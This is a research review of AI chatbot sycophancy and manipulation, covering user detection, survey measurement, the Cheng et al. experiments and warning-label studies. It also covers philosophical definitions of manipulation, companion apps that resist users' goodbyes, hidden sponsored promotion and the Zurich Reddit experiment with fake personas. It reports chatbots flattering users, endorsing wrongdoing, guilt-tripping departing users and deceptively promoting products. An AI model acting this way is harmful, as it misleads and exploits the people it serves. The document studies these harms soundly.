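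The rate also changes between models. When giving guidance about relationships, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. People asked in late 2026 whether they have ever experienced sycophancy may well be remembering models that have since been replaced.

### How users recognise sycophancy

Users describe online how they decided that a chatbot was being sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. About 54,000 people wrote them between July and December 2025. The researchers grouped what they read into themes and paraphrased the quotations so that nobody could trace the writers.

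The easiest sign to spot was the wording. Users complained of answers that opened with "Perfect" or "Excellent", or that called an ordinary technical question unusually perceptive. Such phrases are probably the least harmful form of sycophancy, and many users found them mainly irritating. A developer could remove them without stopping the model from agreeing with bad plans.

Other users tested the chatbot on something they already knew. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, proposed deliberately flawed business ideas and found that it supported them all. This is good evidence because the user knew what a truthful answer would be. But the test takes some expertise, so a beginner who wants advice on a first business can't easily run it.

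Users also reworded questions to see whether the answer changed, and several people in the Chinese article did something similar. A woman who works in computing in Beijing asked AI about a quarrel with her boyfriend. It criticised his behaviour, then criticised hers when she told the story from his side. A screenwriter asked why large language models cause writers so many problems, then why they are so good at writing scripts, and got a well-argued case for each.

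A reversal like this isn't conclusive, because the woman in Beijing probably changed some of the facts when she switched sides. Even an honest adviser who heard only his version might have taken his side. A stronger test would keep the facts fixed and change only the user's apparent preference. Comparisons between chatbots are also inconclusive. Some Reddit users noticed that Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised, but the harsher verdict isn't necessarily more accurate.

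### What users do about it, and who values it

Many users try to change the chatbot's behaviour. About 8% of the discussion that Noshin and colleagues collected concerned custom instructions, which are requests that a user saves in the settings, such as a request to challenge weak reasoning. Some people were convinced that small changes of wording helped, such as writing "Be" instead of "You are", or telling the model what to do instead of what to avoid. These are users' impressions, and few users seem to have compared answers systematically.

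Another common tactic was to hide which answer the user hoped for. One user said that if you ask whether bananas are an allergen and add that you felt unwell after eating one, ChatGPT will convince you never to touch a banana again, but that asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas produces a more balanced answer. However, the neutral question leaves out the symptom, so a user who does have an allergy is more likely to get useful advice from the "biased" question.

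Others skipped past the compliments to the content. Some switched to another chatbot, such as Grok, and some stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

Some people on the forum valued the behaviour, including some who were dealing with trauma, had low self-esteem or had little company. One user who worked in mental health praised an older ChatGPT model for telling people that it had taken courage to seek support. Another compared its manner to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. These users mostly defend validation. A chatbot could acknowledge that asking for help took courage and still disagree with what the person planned to do next.

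It is unclear how large this group is. Noshin and colleagues write that users saw sycophancy negatively in most cases, but by counting emotional words from preset lists, they found 9.96% positive sentiment in the discussion and 9.46% negative. This method can easily mistake sarcasm for approval. Their search terms also included "letter", "press" and "conversation", so the collection probably contains many posts unrelated to sycophancy. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how many users like or dislike sycophancy.

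The reported benefits also come from people who said they felt better, and feeling better doesn't always mean the support was good for them. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT kept the worry going by supplying illness statistics on request, without question. Another described people who drifted away from their friends while ChatGPT told them they were right to do so, which may have felt very supportive at the time.

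## Whether users notice flattery and what it does to them

Users can report flattery in a survey only if they notice it, so surveys undercount it when users mistake excessive praise for an accurate verdict on their work. Users who distrust chatbots may also report deserved praise as flattery, which leads to overcounting. Experiments can help show which error is more common, because the researchers know which participants received a flattering chatbot.

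### How a true rate becomes a reported rate

The share of users who say a chatbot flattered them depends on exposure (how many received excessive praise), detection (how many of those noticed) and false alarms (how many of the others say "yes" anyway):

reported rate = exposure × detection + (1 − exposure) × false alarms.

In January 2025, 23% of users said they had felt flattered. This could mean that flattery is common and mostly unnoticed, or that it is less common and mostly noticed. Invented numbers show how both could produce the same result. If 80% of users had received excessive praise, a quarter of them noticed, and 15% of the other users wrongly reported it, the survey result would be 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.23. If only 25% had received excessive praise, but 80% of them noticed and 4% of the others wrongly reported it, the result would be 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.23.

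Reports can also fall while flattery stays just as common. If developers made flattery subtler, so that users in the first example noticed it 15% of the time instead of 25%, the reported rate would drop from 23% to 15%.

### Novices who missed the difference between two chatbots

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), most participants failed to notice a chatbot's sycophancy even though it was hurting their work. The researchers gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, each with four planted errors. The students spent about 15 minutes on each program, one with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas about what was wrong and the other with a chatbot that corrected those ideas. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a result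 statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

The researchers then asked the students whether the two chatbots had differed. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot reinforcing their ideas or never offering alternatives. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting, and twelve had noticed none. Bo and colleagues combine these last two groups, 17 of the 24 students, when they report that 71% missed the sycophancy. With so few students, the true share who would notice could be from about 15% to 50%.

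The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but said that the correcting one suggested more alternatives and that they had made more progress with it. Many thought they were responsible for the difference themselves. One student blamed a bad session with the sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions.

Twelve students said chatbots they used in everyday life had given inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them, but eight of them still didn't identify the sycophancy in the experiment. People can know that chatbots flatter users and still not recognise flattery in an answer about their own work.

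The experiment may understate how often people notice flattery. Students had only fifteen minutes with a chatbot, and some who first said they had seen no difference could name one when the interviewer pressed them. The researchers also varied only agreement, not praise. The correcting chatbot could call an idea great before explaining what was wrong with it, so a student watching for compliments would have found them in both.

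### Readers who recognised it easily

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) found that people can recognise sycophancy very well. In the main test, 291 people each read one conversation between a chatbot and somebody else about a moral or personal matter. The researchers had told some chatbots to agree with and flatter the user, and others to challenge the user's views. Readers rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight statements, which are grouped into three facets.

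| Facet | What the statements cover | Flattering chatbot | Challenging chatbot | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's viewpoint, without disagreeing or questioning assumptions | 4.46 | 2.70 | 2.17 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to get into the user's good graces | 3.82 | 2.17 | 1.85 |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.46 |
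| All eight statements | | 4.09 | 2.70 | 2.32 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 2.32 means that a randomly chosen reader of a flattering conversation would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. When Rehani and colleagues repeated the test with 295 new readers and different conversations, d fell to 1.57, which is still very large.

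Readers who found a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less, while those who found it excited tended to trust it more. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust, even though readers could see it clearly. The January 2025 survey asked only about feeling flattered, so it probably recorded obsequiousness better than the quiet agreement that misled Bo's students.

### Why the results differ

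Rehani's readers judged specific statements, such as whether the chatbot "showed excessive flattery", with the conversation fresh in their minds. Bo's students had to think of flattery without being prompted. The January 2025 survey falls between the two because it mentioned flattery but relied on people's memories of conversations from months or years before.

Users asked directly about flattery may still answer inaccurately. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people used a chatbot and then rated its sycophancy on a nine-point scale. At least half gave a 5 or more, but 5 was the neutral midpoint. Ratings were about the same for a standard chatbot as for a personalised one.

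The strength of the flattery matters too. Rehani and colleagues compared a flatterer with a critic, a much larger contrast than most users ever meet. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested smaller differences. They had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to be objective, one had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In separate tests where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60%, the mild 45% and the strong 9%.

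The people in the discussions nevertheless gave the default and the two sycophantic versions similar ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust. They rated only the objective version differently, as less respectful and less satisfying. Users who are used to an agreeable chatbot may notice more readily when it stops agreeing than when it agrees even more. But these ratings are indirect evidence, since nobody asked them about sycophancy, and a debate about the working week gives a chatbot few chances to back down on a fact.

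Comparing chatbots can help, but it can't explain why Rehani's readers did better than Bo's students, because each reader saw only one chatbot while the students used two. The students' comparison was poor because they asked each chatbot different questions about a different program, so they could easily attribute any difference to the questions.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 55% chose the affirming one. Those people were especially likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. People could evidently tell the chatbots apart, but many of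 them may have felt understood by what an outsider would call flattery.

Flattery of somebody else may also be easier to spot, as Rehani and colleagues suggest. If Nadia is convinced that her candle subscription is a good idea, a chatbot that agrees just seems correct to her. Her sister might find the same answer absurd. Neither experiment tested this by showing the same conversation to the user and to an outsider.

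The survey probably undercounts users who have received unwarranted agreement. Respondents had to judge their own conversations from memory, usually with nothing to compare them to, and the question didn't mention agreement. It's less clear whether the survey overcounts or undercounts users who have received flattering compliments, because gushing phrases are easy to notice and some users may count ordinary politeness as flattery.

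The size of the undercount is unknown. Bo's students had half an hour to distinguish two chatbots, while the survey asked people whether they had ever felt flattered. Dividing the survey's 23% by the 29% of students who noticed would therefore not give a reliable estimate of exposure, though it produces a figure of 79%.

### What agreement does to people in a conflict

The best-known evidence that unnoticed flattery affects users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first compared 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with human judgements. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The Decoder reports that individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above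 the human rate.

These rates leave out answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the user's action. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers counted, so a rate of nearly 90% doesn't mean that chatbots approve of almost everything. But the models also endorsed the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. All the posts were chosen because the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly. For statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the rate was 47%.

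Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in one of four conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how many points higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on seven-point scales.

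| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
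| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smaller but still substantial when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions. Their belief that they were in the right rose by about 25%, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10%. People also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those whose chatbot had disapproved, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had approved. People's preference for the approving chatbot gives companies a commercial reason to keep it approving.

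Neither a friendly tone nor being told who wrote the reply changed how strongly people felt they were in the right. In one experiment, researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said that users know models flatter them but don't know that sycophancy makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". His co-author Myra Cheng told the Mountain View Voice (2026) that people are sometimes "not even aware that the AI is being sycophantic". Both remarks also apply to Bo's students.

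Participants in Cheng's experiments rated approving and disapproving chatbots as equally objective, and often called the approving ones "fair" or "honest". This was probably partly because the approval was worded like analysis. For example, when a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model's reply described his actions as "unconventional" and attributed them to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. However, ratings of objectivity are only indirect evidence of whether users notice flattery, because someone can notice it and still consider the advice fair.

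### Smaller effects in other experiments

Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, with no group that went without a chatbot. They explain that they didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took supposedly neutral answers as approval. Their results therefore show the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, and some of that difference may have arisen because the disapproving chatbot made people reconsider.

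Hafner and her co-authors compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, whose answers went through a second step to remove validating language. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The researchers measured these outcomes instead of whether people thought they were in the right and were willing to apologise, so this isn't a failed replication. But it suggests that approval alone may have less effect than the *Science* figures imply.

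In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They spent as much time with other people as before. The difference in satisfaction is small. A randomly chosen user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one only about 56% of the time.

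In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people changed their rating of the policy in about 37% of conversations, with no significant difference between the four versions. But people became less sure of themselves in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the default version.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People said which way they were leaning and then decided, either without help or after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. Absorbing the chatbot's slant would have moved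 them further apart, which is what 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions had expected.

Their explanation is that even slanted advice contains useful information, and that people who expect a chatbot to take their side can take that into account. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than people were used to, the two sides converged less, but they ended up no further apart than without a chatbot. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong.

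Experience with AI may help people allow for flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after talking to a chatbot. Among Bo's students, sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of frequent users, although they were no better at describing how the chatbots differed. People may therefore learn to discount flattery without being able to identify it, and a survey would not detect that skill.

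Sycophancy is more worrying in quarrels than in investment decisions. A chatbot that supports the wrong investment may still mention a relevant number, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person.

### Whether warnings help

Telling users about sycophancy should help if the main problem is that they fail to notice it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who discussed real conflicts with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some people saw no label. Others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, the second said that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added that such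 agreement could harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to return, with effects between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did little to change how strongly people felt they were in the right, and didn't make them more willing to make amends.

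The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which is not much less than their effects on trust. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20, and the researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect, so they can't rule out a modest benefit. Even a reduction of 0.20 would be small compared with the effect of approval itself, which works out at roughly 0.6 standard deviations in Cheng's experiment with real conflicts.

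Warnings may do little because they don't change how the conversation feels. People who saw them felt just as understood and cared for as people who didn't. The researchers also cite an experiment in which warnings failed to reduce overconfidence after political discussions, and older research in which flattery worked on people who knew it was insincere. So users who tell a survey that a chatbot flattered them may still have been influenced by it. The warnings' clearest benefit was that people became slightly less likely to want to use the chatbot again.

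## Feeling manipulated

In January 2025, 21% of users said that an LLM had manipulated them, but they had to decide for themselves what "manipulated" meant. Philosophers have proposed several definitions and disagree even about whether familiar examples such as nagging count.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. A chatbot that shows Nadia why her sales forecast is too high is persuading her, because it gives her a reason she can check. One that locked her out of her accounts until she changed the forecast would be coercing her. But not every influence outside these two categories is manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer hardly any reason to hire them, yet few people would call that manipulative.

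The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups. In the first, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. A subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking would be a clear example, though real ones probably have little effect. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a less demanding version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This may fit a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate to get a patient to agree to an operation, but it doesn't fit guilt trips, which are usually obvious.

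The second group treats manipulation as trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant standards. A belief falls short if it is false, and guilt falls short if the person has done nothing wrong. This definition covers guilt trips but doesn't easily cover nagging, because a teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month isn't tricking anyone.

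The third group treats manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion, and nagging is a standard example. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made clear she will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. Most philosophers who write about pressure say only that some manipulation works this way.

Joel Rudinow combined these ideas by defining manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a person's supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why two such different methods both count as manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that no strict definition is possible, and that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has, such as concealment or the exploitation of a vulnerability. If he is right, some users' experiences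 will be borderline however carefully a pollster defines the word.

Flattery can be a means of manipulation. If a chatbot praises Nadia's business sense just before suggesting that she pay for a subscription, the praise may be meant to make her agree. Without such a suggestion, the praise may still give her too high an opinion of herself, but it is less clear that this is manipulation. Errors are harder to separate from trickery because the difference lies in what somebody intended. A wrong tax deadline gives her the same false belief whether the chatbot made a mistake or someone set it up to mislead her.

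### Whether a chatbot needs intentions to manipulate

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's definition influencer-centred because it depends on what the influencer intends. This makes it hard to apply to a language model, since people disagree about whether models have intentions.

Some philosophers think people can manipulate others without consciously planning to. Kate Manne imagines a woman, Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne argues that this is manipulation even though Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron argues that wanting something from a person and being reckless about how one gets it can be enough for manipulation.

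The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several views on whether software can manipulate people. One drops intention from the definition of manipulation, but then it is hard to distinguish manipulation from honest error. Another requires intention and concludes that a program never manipulates anyone, even if it invents an emergency to stop a user from leaving. A compromise is that programs manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether the influence shows people good reasons for what they are being led to do.

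Klenk's approach seems the most practical for chatbots, because investigators can examine how much care a developer took without deciding whether the model has a mind. A developer who trained a model only to win approval would be careless in this sense, since a bad reason that pleased people would earn as much reward as a good one. A developer who also rewarded accuracy would be less careless. But the approach may count too much as manipulation, because a carelessly trained model would sometimes give good reasons, and it would be odd to call those answers manipulative.

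The other definitions also differ in how much they depend on intention. Someone reading a conversation can often see that a reply pressured the user. They may also discover that an influence was hidden, for example by finding out that a company had paid for a recommendation. But they usually can't tell trickery from error without knowing why the chatbot wrote what it did.

### Four conversations that could get the same answer

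The table applies three of the definitions to four conversations.

| What happens | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion chatbot begs the user not to leave | No | Yes, if it has no real need of the user | Yes |
| A chatbot recommends a product without revealing that the seller paid | Yes | Yes, if the user takes the advice to be impartial | No |
| A true argument changes the user's mind | No | No, unless it leaves out something important | No |
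| A chatbot refuses a request and appears to moralise | No | Only if it provokes undeserved guilt | Slight at most |

Giving someone a true argument is the clearest case of persuasion. Suppose a chatbot points out that Nadia's forecast assumes no customer will ever cancel, and she gives up the business. She might feel manipulated because she had wanted encouragement, but the argument wouldn't count as manipulation under any of the definitions. It might count if the chatbot had described every failed candle company it could find and left out the successful ones, because that selection would mislead her even though each statement was true.

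Suppose Nadia asks for twenty fake customer reviews, and the chatbot declines, adding that fake reviews cheat her customers. She may find this preachy, but the chatbot has openly given her a relevant reason. The encyclopedia suggests that making people feel guilty may not be manipulative when they are planning something seriously wrong. It also says that someone who keeps offering unwelcome rational arguments goes too far but isn't being manipulative. Nadia would have a better complaint if she had asked for a firm letter to a supplier who owed her money, and the chatbot had made her feel cruel for wanting it back.

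In all four conversations, the user could sincerely tell a pollster that she felt manipulated. In everyday speech the word usually expresses disapproval, so people may use it for anything they resent. The paid recommendation is manipulative by two of the definitions, but the user who received it is the least likely to say "yes", because she may never learn about the payment. The 21% could therefore be too high because some users resented a refusal, or too low because others didn't know about a hidden promotion, and the figure doesn't show which effect is larger.

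### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The best-known study of manipulative chatbots, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), concerns what companion apps write when a user tries to leave. These apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three collections of conversations for 60 common farewell expressions. They found them in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% in the other two collections. In the longest conversations, the share rose above half.

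They then tested six popular companion apps, with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". No real users were leaving, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". Two of the researchers read the app's reply and decided whether it used any of six manipulative tactics. They agreed almost perfectly and counted only replies on which they agreed.

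Five of the apps used at least one tactic in 37.4% of replies on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, used none. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said the number was much larger than he and his colleagues had expected.

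High agreement between the two researchers shows that they applied their categories consistently, but other people might disagree about what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Friends often say this to each other out of politeness. On three of the apps, the researchers also talked to popular characters created for role play, and some users may choose a possessive character on purpose. Replies in which the chatbot claimed to need the user or refused to let them go are stronger evidence of manipulation.

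In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics taken from the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange in which a fictional app used one of the same tactics, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

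| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages people then sent | Extra seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
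| Says it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. Another 3% of manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiments didn't test.

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The most effective one added about three messages and less than a minute and a half. The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages and is so large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost none. Many of the extra messages repeated that the person was leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found this in about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations they read. In those conversations, about 43% of people replied politely and 15% objected, sometimes calling the chatbot creepy.

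In the researchers' statistical analysis, curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. Anger was linked to more messages and more words but not to more time, which is consistent with people writing a quick complaint and leaving. Guilt explained none of the effect, perhaps because people don't become very attached to a chatbot in 15 minutes. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of chatting as after 15.

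Readers in the last experiment rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The needy and forceful replies made them more likely to want to quit the app and to criticise it to others, but the hint, which had held people longest, did neither. A company that dropped only the tactics customers complained about could therefore keep the most effective one. Recognising the tactic may offer some protection. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reported that people who perceive a manipulative intention are less inclined to keep chatting out of curiosity.

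The researchers leave open whether developers wrote these tactics into their apps or the models picked them up in training. The tactics probably account for only a small part of the 21% in the general survey, because few people use such apps. In Pew's 2026 survey, for example, only 3% of adults used Character.ai. The tactics may be more relevant to Elon's companion users, 27% of whom said that AI seems to want to keep them talking.

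### Sponsored books that shoppers didn't recognise

Hidden promotion changes people's choices more than pleading does, and most people don't notice it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot using one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

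| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its purpose | 40.7% | 9.5% |

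The last column assigns an accuracy of zero to people who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot said they noticed any bias, and only 14.6% did when the chatbot hid its purpose. Most of those who noticed could name the promoted books. If people reported hidden promotion at these rates, a survey would miss more than three-quarters of it.

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbot wasn't promoting them on their merits, which makes the test a good example of carelessness in Klenk's sense. The labels told people exactly which books the chatbot was promoting, but the share who chose one fell by only about 6 percentage points, which could be chance. This is a problem for the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which implies that the labels ended most of the manipulation even though most of its effect remained.

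After choosing, people could keep their book or take one dollar instead, and 30–39% kept the book. Salvi and colleagues then told them about the sponsorship and let them change their minds. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels from the start, though Salvi and colleagues read it as a reaction against manipulation. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

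The researchers in this experiment told the models to promote the books, so the results don't show how often chatbots do this in ordinary use. Models do tend to comply when asked. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle instruction from the company running the chatbot. The paper's own remedy, having users ask for a table, defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

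Americans are split on what current AI tools prioritise when they recommend products. YouGov (2026) asked 8,306 adults in January 2026, and none of the four answers drew more than 35%. The results were similar when YouGov asked about the future.

### What people recognise when they can compare answers

People are much better at spotting promotion when they see it next to a neutral answer. Researchers interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) about "dark patterns", a web design term for features that steer people into things they might not otherwise do, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. Each person read eleven pairs of chatbot answers and said whether either answer felt manipulative or deceptive. One answer in each pair was manipulative in the researchers' view.

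In one pair, a user asked which colour of light helps people sleep. One answer added an unrequested list of night lights to buy, with prices, and 31 of the 34 people (91%) recognised it as manipulative. Only 22% noticed bias in the book experiment, which also asked people directly, but the book shoppers had requested recommendations and had no neutral version to compare them with.

Fewer people recognised the less obvious behaviour. Half objected to excessive flattery, and 56% objected to a needlessly long answer. Some thought praise was normal politeness from a chatbot. One person said flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

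Some interviewees also treated what may have been errors as trickery. Chatbots sometimes invent academic references, and one participant thought the chatbot was making things up to look authoritative. Others were reluctant to use the word "manipulative". One said that a chatbot's sudden personal question had crossed a line and made him uncomfortable, but he didn't describe it as manipulation.

Some people felt deceived only after seeing a different answer or hearing an explanation. One woman at first found it heart-warming that a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. After reading a more responsible answer, she said she felt deceived by the first.

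### Reddit users who found out afterwards

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments in these debates. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released.

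The Zurich researchers say they used language models to guess people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and tailored some of the replies to those guesses. For each post, models wrote sixteen possible replies and another model chose one, which the researchers posted after a random delay. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that team members reviewed the comments before posting them.

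Many of the comments were written as if by invented people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of comments claimed an identity of this kind, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reported that a draft of the Zurich study found the comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by deltas.

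The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. The researchers decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The moderators said people didn't visit the forum to debate with AI or take part in experiments.

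The experiment manipulated people under the hidden-influence definition, even if every argument was sound, because they couldn't easily have found out what was influencing them. Under the trickery definition, whether someone was manipulated depends more on what changed their mind. People can check a public statistic, and it is no less true because a program cited it, but anyone persuaded by the program's claimed experience as a counsellor relied on evidence that never existed. Three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources such as laws or research, so at least 39% must have combined these with claims of personal experience. Readers of those comments may not know which of the two convinced them.

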